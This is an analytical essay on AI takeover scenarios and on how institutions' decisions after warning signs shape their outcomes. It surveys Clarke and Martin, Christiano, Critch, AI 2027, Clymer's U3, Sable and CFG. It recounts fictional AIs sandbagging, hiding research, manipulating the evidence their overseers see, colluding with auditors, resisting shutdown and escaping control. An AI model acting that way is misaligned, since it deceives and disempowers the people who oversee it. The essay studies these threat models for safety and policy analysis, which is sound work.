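# Who decides after the warning: institutions as branch points in AI takeover scenarios

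## How takeover scenarios have described the human response

In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals that people would not endorse make the most consequential decisions about the future. Most accounts of how one could happen begin with misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. No takeover has happened, so researchers have studied the possibility mainly through scenarios, short stories that start in a world much like the present one and end with people having lost control of it. In some of them humanity goes extinct, and in others people live on in reasonable comfort but have no say in anything important.

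By 2021 there were so many takeover scenarios that it was hard to see where they disagreed. A scenario framework helps by providing a set of variables for distinguishing and comparing them.

The human response is everything people and institutions do once there are signs that an AI system is misaligned, whether they patch the software, pass a law or carry on as before. It may include decision points, which are moments when an identifiable person or body makes a choice that the outcome depends on. For example, when a forecast at six in the morning predicts heavy snow, a head teacher must decide whether to close the school. This is a decision point because she makes the choice, using the information she has at six, and whether four hundred children are out on the roads depends on it. The snow is a matter of chance and the parents' habit of leaving late is background, so neither is a decision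 point.

### Clarke and Martin's framework

In September 2021 Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin argued that three variables were enough to distinguish seven takeover scenarios then in circulation. One is speed, meaning whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest, or grow gradually. Another is whether a single AI system takes over or many do.

The third variable is the kind of alignment failure. In an outer alignment failure, the developers train the system on a measure that does not capture what they want, and the system learns to pursue that measure. For instance, a policing system trained to reduce reported crime may suppress reports rather than prevent crime. In an inner alignment failure, the system picks up some other goal during training, such as avoiding shutdown, because that goal happened to correlate with good scores. Clarke and Martin compare this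 with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced humans who care about many other things.

The oldest of the seven stories is the "brain in a box", in which one system quickly becomes superintelligent in a world otherwise like today's and seizes control. Most of the rest come from two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch. In Christiano's two-part "What failure looks like", society hands more and more work to AI systems, which either pursue poor measures of what people want (part 1) or hide unrelated goals until a crisis (part 2). *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) is a more detailed version of part 1 in which people notice problems and fix them. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the "Production Web", in which automated companies trade with one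 another until, over several years, humans lose control of them, and a faster variant called the "flash economy". In the seventh story, by Daniel Kokotajlo, progress is gradual until one AI system pulls ahead of its rivals.

The last column below comes from a companion post that Clarke and Martin published nine days later.

| Scenario | Speed | AI systems | Alignment failure | Human decisions listed |
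|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Develop the AI; possibly deploy it |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer | Develop the AI; release it openly or share the research |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer | Develop; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs |
| Christiano's detailed version | Slow | Many | Outer | Develop; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs and small disasters |
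| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer | Develop; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs and small disasters |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner | Develop; automate on a large scale; respond inadequately to warning signs and escalating disasters |
| Gradual progress, one winner | Slow | One | Outer or inner | Develop; one government or research group concentrates the effort and gains a strong lead |

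Three of the stories have identical values on all three variables. Clarke and Martin distinguish them by how crude the training objective is, with the Production Web's the crudest, followed by that of Christiano's detailed version and then part 1. They conclude that a cruder objective leads to earlier and worse accidents, so competitive pressure has to be stronger to explain why nobody steps in. In this part of the framework, the human response is as bad as it needs to be for the story to reach its ending.

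They also list six secondary variables. Agency is how far the systems make and carry out long-term plans, and generality is how wide their abilities are. All seven scenarios assume a great deal of both. Homogeneity is how alike the systems are, which matters because systems with similar goals could pool their resources and take control sooner. The fourth variable is whether the systems cooperate or conflict with each other. The remaining two are competitive pressure and the mechanism that makes the takeover irreversible. Of the nine variables, only competitive pressure directly concerns what people do.

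### "Crucial decisions" in the companion post

The companion post deals with the social and technical assumptions behind the same seven stories. Its four variables are "crucial decisions", competitive pressures, takeover capabilities (what the AI systems must be able to do to win) and the "hackability" of alignment (how far short-term fixes are enough to keep systems behaving well). Because the first variable covers human choices, the complaint that older frameworks ignored them is wrong as it stands.

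Clarke and Martin treat crucial decisions and competitive pressures as two views of the same thing. Up close, a company makes a particular mistake, such as deploying a dangerous system. From further away, economic or political incentives push everyone towards similar mistakes. Decisions about regulation can in turn strengthen or weaken those incentives.

Clarke and Martin then compare fast and slow stories. In a brain-in-a-box story, the human choices come early, when someone develops the system and perhaps releases it, and afterwards nobody has time to respond. A slow story covers years in which systems misbehave and people notice. There may be warning shots, small disasters that show the technology is unsafe. Such a story needs an explanation of why so many companies and governments carry on regardless. Clarke and Martin think an ineffective response explains why nobody prevents takeover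 in slow stories, as speed does in fast ones.

These scenarios give several reasons to expect an ineffective response. AI is profitable in the short run, and states fear falling behind militarily. The people who gain from a misbehaving system have the money and motive to weaken regulation. The situation may also be ambiguous, because life may be improving in every way that is easy to measure while the misbehaviour stays hidden or takes years to appear.

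They leave open how strong these pressures would be, and contrast two precedents. After 1945, the nuclear powers refrained from using their weapons in wars where doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. The greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and a scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. They think the nuclear precedent would hold only if a small version of the disaster had already happened, harm followed quickly from the bad choice, and everyone was sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. A developer with one ambiguous test result fails at least the last of these conditions.

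The most useful part of the post is its treatment of warning signs. It argues that the danger is greatest when misbehaviour is neither very easy nor very hard to fix. If quick fixes work on systems of every strength, there is no takeover. If they never work, accidents pile up and people probably stop. In between, fixes work on weak systems, each success persuades people to hand over more responsibility, and the fixes then fail on a strong system. A warning sign can therefore do harm if people respond with a patch that works for the time being. Martin added two worries in the comments. Small disasters might damage the institutions that need to respond, and systems that plan far ahead might cause no early accidents because they would expect to be caught.

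The four variables trade off against each other. When people make better decisions under less pressure, a disaster requires more capable AI systems and a harder alignment problem.

The framework includes human decisions but describes them in little detail. In the last column of the table, only the bottom row identifies who acts, and only as "one government or research group". In their general discussion of crucial decisions, Clarke and Martin refer to "governments and companies", but they do not ask who inside a company could stop a training run, or what that person would have heard about the system beforehand. They say it is very difficult to predict what choices people will make, and they don't try. Instead, they use the decisions to judge plausibility, treating a scenario as less likely the more separate choices have to go wrong.

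That test depends on who makes each decision, which the scenarios leave out. Suppose a scenario requires four decisions to go wrong, each with even odds. If four unconnected institutions make them, the chance that all four go wrong is one in sixteen. If one executive team makes all four in the same month, under the same pressure and with the same bad information, the chance could be close to one in two.

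Clarke and Martin vary the quality of human decisions once, in their own scenario, "Compounding Disasters". They assume very incompetent decisions, very strong competitive pressure and misbehaviour that is very hard to fix. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, or autonomous weapons attack cities, and the damage leaves society too weak to resist even fairly modest AI systems. They still apply one level of incompetence to the whole of society.

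The idea of treating a human choice as a variable is older than 2021, as Clarke and Martin acknowledge. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) objected that discussion had focused on an AI escaping from its creators, when the creators might simply let it out. He listed possible motives: profit or competition, crime or terrorism, ethical conviction, confidence that the system is safe, and desperation, for example in someone close to death. He also described a confined AI that officially only advises a corporation but in practice runs it, because its advice has never been wrong and employees who could refuse to follow it don't want to risk their jobs. This comes closer than anything in the 2021 table to explaining how a person decides.

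### Who chooses in two of the stories

Christiano's 2021 story describes an economy that becomes automated over about three years. The early failures are small. An AI financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter when it had no revenue. People respond sensibly by adding sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising the behaviour in training. Christiano says at the start that he expects society to handle AI less competently in reality than it does in the story.

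For a while after this, people could still stop. They understand enough to shut everything down, or at least to leave the new factories idle while experts work out what is going on. But the United States cannot stop alone without accepting military irrelevance, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of what would happen if China kept going.

The closest the story comes to a decision point is a choice that nobody in particular faces. Christiano mentions a frightened defence establishment, chief executives who get their talking points from AI assistants, and regulators who adopt policies that AI-assisted lobbyists push. But he describes the choice itself as one "we" face, and no president, committee or board meets to settle it. The closest he comes to a rule for deciding is his remark that people can tell when a proposed regulation would reduce competitiveness, and strongly prefer ones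 that wouldn't. For a time watchdogs can explain why people should be scared, and their warnings lead to real change. Later nobody can tell real alarms from bogus ones, and the public goes numb. AI auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem, but never one they can demonstrate in a way people would understand. A president could distrust the forecasts, given what produced them, and open talks with China, or could just as easily take them at face value, but Christiano does not discuss the difference.

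Critch's Production Web mentions institutions only in passing. Directors of the automated companies are "concerned and overwhelmed". Nobody can bring a successful legal case, because the law judges harm by consumer welfare and the goods are very cheap. In one version, some people ask government officials to shut the companies down, but the officials find no way to do it short of civil war.

Critch deliberately says little about these figures because he is describing what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even though people drift to the front or the back and one wanders off and catches up. He rewrites the Production Web so that software replaces engineers before managers, or so that banks automate themselves instead of losing their role, and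 competition leads to the same ending each time.

He does something similar with a war story. Two countries build systems to detect an attack. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other a human team watches the output under public orders to retaliate. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. This is weaker support for his view than it may seem, because he has the team follow its orders. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

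In the comments under the story, Christiano asked Critch why a loyal automated chief executive wouldn't sit down with the directors and explain where things were heading. Critch replied that the directors would have given up those meetings themselves. At first the automated executive checks in regularly. Then the board finds that the meetings make the company slower than its rivals and tells the executive to go ahead without them, even though it may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this. Critch's reply describes a complete decision point, with an identifiable body, a warning and a choice, but he gave it only in answer to a question. His position implies that almost any board would choose the same way, and evidence about real boards could count for or against that claim.

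More recent writing still tends to treat the human response as a matter of degree. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) complains that well-known stories, including AI 2027, assume a fairly functional human defence and so need an extremely capable AI to beat it. He wants more stories in which moderately capable systems win because people respond badly. For example, a ministry might order a developer to switch off its safety filters, or a developer might leave out an alignment technique because it adds 2% to costs. These are choices by particular people, but he classes them all as low competence, as if it were one quantity. A reader objected that AI 2027's lead author does not regard the story's American government as competent at all. If readers can't agree on how competent a government is in a story they have all read, a single scale of competence is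 probably too blunt for comparing stories.

A scenario framework can treat the human response as one background assumption, somewhere between competent and incompetent, or it can represent who has the authority to stop an AI developer, what information reaches them and how they decide. Which approach is better depends largely on whether different people would choose differently given the same evidence of misalignment, and whether they would do so early enough to change the outcome.

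## AI 2027 and other scenarios that turn on a human decision

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether a company should keep using an AI system that may be misaligned. In one ending, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people keep control, though only a small group has much of it.

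AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance, the kind of official who might one day sit on such a committee, has told an interviewer that he read the story.

### From the first anomalies to the committee

In AI 2027, the company is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. Together the copies make a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week, and they also run the company's cybersecurity. An older model, Agent-3, checks their work and reports anything suspicious to human staff, but Agent-4 is much cleverer than Agent-3.

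Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks, and honesty only where trainers could check the answers, so it developed a drive to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown. Readers learn this at once, but OpenBrain's staff have to infer it from indirect signs.

One sign of misalignment is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to them. Noise should make them worse at everything, so they may have been underperforming deliberately. Probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal activity, also detect activity related to deception and AI takeover in copies whose tasks don't call for it. The researchers then deliberately train some models to be misaligned, and find that the company's methods would neither reliably remove the misalignment nor detect it.

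The evidence is inconclusive. Probes give false positives, and as far as OpenBrain can tell, every one of these warnings could be false. The experiment with deliberately misaligned models showed that OpenBrain's tests can miss misalignment, which is a good reason to worry about the tests but doesn't show that the model in question is misaligned.

The most worried researchers compile the evidence in an internal memo. In tense meetings, the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4, go back to Agent-3 and use it to design a system that is less capable but easier to understand. Sceptics reply that the alarms may be false, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in secure data centres with Agent-3 watching it. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they call the evidence circumstantial. DeepCent is only two months behind, and pausing alone might hand the lead to China, so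 they keep using Agent-4.

This is already a decision point, although nobody votes. It could easily have been the last one, because few people outside the company were in a position to object. OpenBrain had assured the President that its systems were thoroughly tested and obedient. It had promised to show its models to the UK's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counted only public releases as deployment. Earlier in the year, some employees sympathetic to AI safety had lost their jobs in a security clearance process because of fears that they would become whistleblowers.

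In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times anyway. Congress sends out subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House is frightened of the AI and of how powerful OpenBrain has become. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest. It then expands its contract with the company to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

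The committee then hears much the same argument as the leaders did. The concerned researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because years of progress are happening in weeks and the whole project depends on a system that may be working against them. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would lose America its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty.

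The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continued at almost full speed. The offer is tempting to a divided committee because members can support it without denying that there is a problem.

### Two votes of six to four

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain adjusts the written rules for the model's behaviour and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The safety team sends more urgent memos, but the company ignores them as it did the earlier ones.

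By November Agent-5 is good enough at office politics to influence what evidence the committee sees. The committee also has reason to relax because nothing bad has happened since the vote. DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's leader, now also scared of misalignment, offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. In mid-2030 the AI that succeeds Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

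In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Agent-4 keeps running, but OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise fivefold. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work and get contradictory answers. They conclude that it has been hiding discoveries so that it could pass its own goals to the next system. OpenBrain's leaders then shut it down.

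The slowdown sets OpenBrain back. Agent-4 could speed up AI research seventyfold, but its more transparent replacement, Safer-1, manages only twentyfold at first, and by December DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain regains its lead only because the President uses the Defense Production Act to move computing power to it from five trailing companies, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The leaders of those companies could have fought the plan in court, but they accept it in return for a place in the merged project.

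The two votes also lead to different evidence. In the race ending, the committee's choice removes the warning signs, and their absence becomes a reason to trust the system. In the slowdown ending, a choice made on the same ambiguous evidence gives researchers the time and access to find proof. A framework that gave the evidence a single rating, from weak to strong, would miss this, because the strength of the evidence in November depends on what the committee does in October.

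AI 2027 gives no clear reason why the votes differ. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but in the race ending the public is just as angry and the researchers have given the same briefing. Two members have to change their minds, and we never find out who they are. They might be officials who were more afraid of Congress than of China, or executives who noticed that the chief executive wasn't really neutral. This is a serious gap, because we can't learn from the vote what kind of committee would be more likely to stop.

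Even in the good ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain overrides a warning under pressure from a rival, much as it does in the bad ending. By April 2028 it has a superintelligent system, Safer-4, and its researchers disagree about whether the system is aligned. The AIs themselves wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that it is safe. Some of the team beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Things turn out well for humanity because Safer-4 is in fact aligned, which nobody could confirm when OpenBrain made the choice.

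### How much weight the authors put on the vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as a forecast, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so they then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave humans in control. The matching committee votes in the two endings are therefore not a claim that both choices were equally likely.

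The slowdown ending is not a recommendation either. The authors think the committee was right to slow down, but in a note beside the branching point they say they don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. In their epilogue, quoted in *AI 202X*, a later scenario on the forum LessWrong, they add that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment.

Slowing down saves people in this ending because, once enough experts examine Agent-4, they expose its deception within weeks and then find a training method that produces the goals they intended. If they had failed at either step, the vote to slow down might have ended about as badly as the vote to continue. The ending also assumes that the company can switch off a misaligned model. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption.

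The committee that prevents an AI takeover in October 2027 also poses a different kind of danger a month later. After the merger, it has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President, and it must approve every change to the AIs' governing rules. Some of its members fantasise about taking over the world. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the same team, calls this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending.

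AI 2027 describes its forecast as much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and says AI abilities could plausibly grow up to five times faster or slower during 2027. Slower growth would change the committee's position a great deal. When a system makes a year of progress every week, a month spent gathering evidence can use up the whole lead, but at a fifth of that speed the same month would use up much less of it.

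### Scenarios with other deciders, or none

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, the recommendation it had left out of the earlier story. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause in frontier AI research by agreement between the two countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready but can't prevent it.

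In Plan A, two governments make the important choice, and each needs to know what is happening in the other's data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the case that this is practical. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other, and monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. A secret project on smuggled chips would be too small to keep up.

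Even so, they put the chance of anything like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. So they doubt that governments will make this choice much more than they doubt that it would work. These are guesses, but by people who have spent longer than most working out such scenarios in detail.

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, puts governments in a far weaker position. He imagines a superintelligent system, U3, that secretly gains control of its developer's computers, undermines the safety measures there and spreads to other countries. It then uses false intelligence to start a conventional war between the major powers, and releases engineered diseases while they fight. A few people survive in places that U3 manages. The governments do make a very important choice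 when they go to war, but they base it on evidence that U3 invented. Better judgment might not have helped them much without a source of information that U3 couldn't reach.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story in which no human decision prevents the catastrophe. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, and its engineers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable gradually escapes their control and kills everyone. People in the story make choices, including leaving Sable running, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the book's online *Resources for Part II* that they included several alternative turns of events to show that none of them leads anywhere good. They don't offer the story as a prediction, and they think the outcome is easier to predict than the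 route to it.

If every route from the overnight run ends in extinction, the only decision that matters is whether to build such a system at all. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that the story needs a sudden leap in ability, which comes from an invented technique for running the model at a larger scale. He thinks a gradual loss of control is at least as plausible, and arguably harder to stop because it is less dramatic. A gradual loss wouldn't make people respond any better, but it would give them more chances to decide.

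| Scenario and who decides | On what evidence | By what rule | Under what pressure | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, September 2027: OpenBrain's leaders | Odd test results, probe readings and the safety team's memo | Leaders' own judgment | DeepCent is two months behind | They keep using Agent-4, and someone leaks the memo |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: the Oversight Committee | The same evidence, which other researchers dispute | Majority vote, 6–4 to continue | DeepCent is two months behind; the public is angry | Quick fixes hide the problem, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 |
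| *AI 2027*, race ending, November 2027: the President | China's offer of a treaty; no visible trouble since the vote | His own judgment, on OpenBrain's advice | America appears to be winning | He refuses the offer and the race continues |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: the Oversight Committee | The same evidence as in the race ending | Majority vote, 6–4 to slow down | DeepCent is two months behind; the public is angry | Researchers find proof, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and a small group controls its successors |
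| *AI 2040*: the American and Chinese governments | The expected dangers of superintelligence | Both governments agree and can check each other | Rivalry between the two countries | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| Clymer: governments of the major powers, choosing war | Intelligence that the AI has made up | — | An apparent threat from a rival power | War and engineered disease leave a few survivors under AI control |
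| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: nobody whose choice changes the ending | — | — | — | Sable escapes and everyone dies |

*AI 2027* describes its decisions in more detail than the other scenarios, but it doesn't specify how sure each member has to be before voting to stop, only that the majority decides. The closest it comes is a footnote to the slowdown ending, about the evidence that finally persuades OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. There, enough evidence means enough for the company's leadership, which would be "far more than enough evidence for most people". This implies that the leaders of an AI company would demand much stronger proof than most people, so in the story the timing of the shutdown depends partly on who has the authority to order it.

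## The case for treating the human response as one background assumption

Some scenario writers state only once how well people will respond to signs of misalignment. The whole description might be "Governments react slowly and companies carry on."

Few people argue openly for treating the human response as one background assumption. Critch comes close, since he thinks competition leads to the same ending whoever is in charge. Soares has argued that even a disaster would probably do little to change how governments behave. Most others do so only as a working habit. Clarke and Martin never claim that institutions are unimportant, and readers mostly have to infer why a framework leaves institutions out.

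Treating the human response as a background assumption made more sense when few people expected any warning. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that early arguments about AI safety often assumed things would go from seeming fine to being lost quite quickly, with no public display of misalignment in between. Such scenarios include no human response to describe. The post suggests that this assumption looks weaker now, partly because AI capabilities are uneven and progress may be gradual. If there is a warning, somebody has to respond to it, so a vague description of the response now needs a better justification.

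### The number of scenarios

Clarke and Martin's three main variables have roughly two values each, which allows eight types of scenario. Suppose a framework also recorded who can halt a system (a company, a government or both), how much they know (everything, something or nothing) and how they decide (one person's judgment, a majority vote or a rule fixed beforehand). Adding these three variables would split each type into 27, for a total of 216, which is too many to write or read as separate stories.

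The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, faced this problem when it built AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team started with 25 variables and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant combinations and grouped the rest into about ten stories, partly to avoid overwhelming readers. If it had also included the three institutional variables, it would have started with 13,824 combinations.

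One variable that CFG dropped marks a decision point, when a leading company has crossed a danger threshold in its own safety policy without the required safeguards and in theory should have to pause. CFG was very unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on. If the company did pause, CFG expected the main effects to be on which developers were ahead and on the chance of a treaty, which other variables already covered. So the framework includes the results of human decisions, such as whether at least twenty countries have made a binding agreement, but not how anyone reached them. CFG wanted its variables to be as independent of each other as possible, and it doesn't claim that the deciders are unimportant.

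The figure of 216 overstates the work, because it assumes that every variable applies to every story. In a brain-in-a-box scenario nobody has time to respond, so there is no point in writing 27 versions of the response. Writers can limit branches to the choices that matter, as AI 2027 does with one vote and two endings. CFG's story of an arms race between America and China originally ended in open conflict, but the team also added a second ending after outside experts suggested that governments might act with more restraint. It folded a variation into another story unless the variation changed the story's policy implications. That rule is sensible, and it excludes an institutional variable only when the variable doesn't affect those implications.

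### Predicting a vote

Suppose each member of a ten-person committee has a 40% chance of voting to halt, independently of the others. The chance of at least six votes to halt is about 17%. If each member's chance is 60%, it rises to about 63%. To tell these two committees apart, forecasters would need to estimate the views of ten strangers quite accurately. Real members also influence each other, which makes the estimate harder.

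A scenario that specifies an exact vote can therefore make a guess look like knowledge. The extra detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. A writer who guesses who decides, what they know and how they choose, with three equally likely options for each, would get all three right one time in 27. The broader claim that governments will probably respond badly is much more likely to be right.

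Even people who have worked on the same scenario disagree about what governments will do. Friedman (2026), in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that AI 2040's authors give their plan chances of happening that range from 3% to 15%. They also think there is about a 48% chance that the agreement between America and China would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. CFG considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios but decided against it.

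But a detailed story can be useful without being a good forecast, because writing it out shows what the outcome depends on. While drafting a scenario in which America and China agree to pause, writers at the AI Futures Project realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. They could learn this without knowing whether the two governments would ever sign. They then added a crash programme to an earlier part of the story to develop the technology, and changed their own policy priorities. When the AI Futures Project published AI 2040, it said the whole point was to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions like doom or utopia.

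A story can only show what the outcome is sensitive to if its author's other beliefs are right, though. A writer who thought that researchers would need ten years to expose Agent-4, instead of a few weeks, would conclude that the committee's vote in AI 2027 hardly mattered.

Unpredictability is also a poor reason to give a variable one fixed value. A farmer who can't predict August's rainfall plans for both a wet month and a dry one. CFG left out the 2024 American presidential election because it expected the effects to show up in its other variables. The election took place midway through the project, and the team updated its scenarios to reflect Donald Trump's re-election campaign, among other developments.

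### Pressures that would move almost anyone

If competition is strong enough, it may hardly matter who is in charge. A chief executive who pauses when a rival is two months behind may lose the lead, then the investors, and then the job, and the next chief executive will know that pausing led to the firing. If nineteen out of twenty plausible chief executives would keep training in that position, knowing which one is in charge will rarely change a forecast.

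Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, bases his pessimism about governments on their response to biological risks. In early 2021 he was advising people to do all they could to improve government policy on these risks, as practice for AI. One obvious goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The pandemic had just killed millions of people, and hardly anyone profits from the research. Yet he says they managed to do "approximately nothing". He expects coordination on AI to be even harder, because AI has enormous economic forces behind it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

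The gain-of-function example doesn't fit the argument about competition very well. By Soares's own account, the only force behind the research was a few researchers who thought it was interesting and might be helpful. If governments failed to act against so little pressure, something other than competition must have held them back. Soares has some sympathy with the idea that the people giving good advice were too junior, although he doubts that good advisers have much real impact and would like a way to test this. If seniority does matter, the failure is partly explained by who was advising governments.

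The American position has also shifted since then. In a note to *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research. The country had a different president by then, though scientists were still arguing about where the virus came from. This was only one country, and there was still almost no global coordination, but economic pressure doesn't easily explain the change.

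*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong post that calls for action now instead of waiting for a disaster, gives better support for the structural argument. It considers several kinds of warning and finds that the people who receive them would often want more AI. Generals who see AI speed up their targeting want to use it more widely. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, companies can argue that defenders need the same abilities. After a pandemic, health officials would probably use AI to respond and to prepare for the next one. These people have different jobs and kinds of authority, but each has a reason to keep using AI. Most of this is prediction, however, and there has been no AI-caused pandemic to test it.

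The post grades each kind of warning on seven criteria, including whether the event is sudden and whether people blame AI for it. It mentions an eighth, whether a good policy is ready with well-placed people to argue for it, but doesn't grade it because it depends little on the type of event. Leaving it out makes sense for comparing events, but it omits most of what you would need to predict how a particular government would respond.

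One commenter on Soares's post listed dangers that governments did act on, including the September 11 attacks, the Y2K computer bug and the risk from asteroids. Another, who had been in Britain during the pandemic, came away thinking that policy was easy to influence. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a much harder problem than any of these. I think the reply is fair, since none of those responses required a country to halt one of its most valuable industries. But the examples make it hard to assign a government a single level of competence, because the same government can respond well to one warning and badly to the next. The first commenter suggested that the response depends partly on whether the danger could affect the decision-makers personally and whether they have influential advisers.

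Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession. After September 11, America overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, but only if people in government were ready beforehand. If so, the result of a warning depends partly on who is in office when it comes.

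Competitive pressure also depends on somebody's judgment, because someone has to estimate how close a rival is and decide whether losing the lead would be worse than losing control of the system. Warnings require judgment too. In a comment under Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2023 that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so one person may see a warning where another sees a trivial bug. Two directors could read the same test results, face the same rival and disagree about whether to stop.

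### Political will and lead time

Someone could accept that deciders differ and still think that a single number captures most of the difference. That number might be political will, meaning how much the people in power are prepared to give up for safety, or lead time, meaning how many months ahead the leading developer is. CFG kept a version of lead time among its nine variables, because a one-year lead would give the developer more time to work on alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene.

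A number like this can replace the institutional detail if learning who made the decision wouldn't change a forecast that already uses the number. If a company spends six months of its lead on safety research, the forecast may be the same whether its board voted for the delay or a president ordered it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will reduces the risk of AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, describes his scale, which runs from Plan D to Plan A. In Plan D, roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, countries make and enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the risk falls from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A. He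 later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which makes the relative reduction 58% rather than 84%.

The revised figure shows that the scale leaves out how well people carry out a plan. According to the CeSIA post, 7% requires a near-ideal Plan A. So the risk could be anywhere from 7% to 19% with much the same political will.

Friedman argues that this might vary so much because a state's capacity is specific to particular tasks, so governments can't gain it just by becoming frightened enough. China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but much worse at independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. America has strong courts and a lot of private expertise, but private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls government spending, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Two equally determined governments could therefore achieve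 very different things.

He also objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes the scenario as a wish list, not another prediction. This is a reasonable defence, because a writer who asks what a good response would achieve can assume one, although the scenario is then no evidence of how likely that response is.

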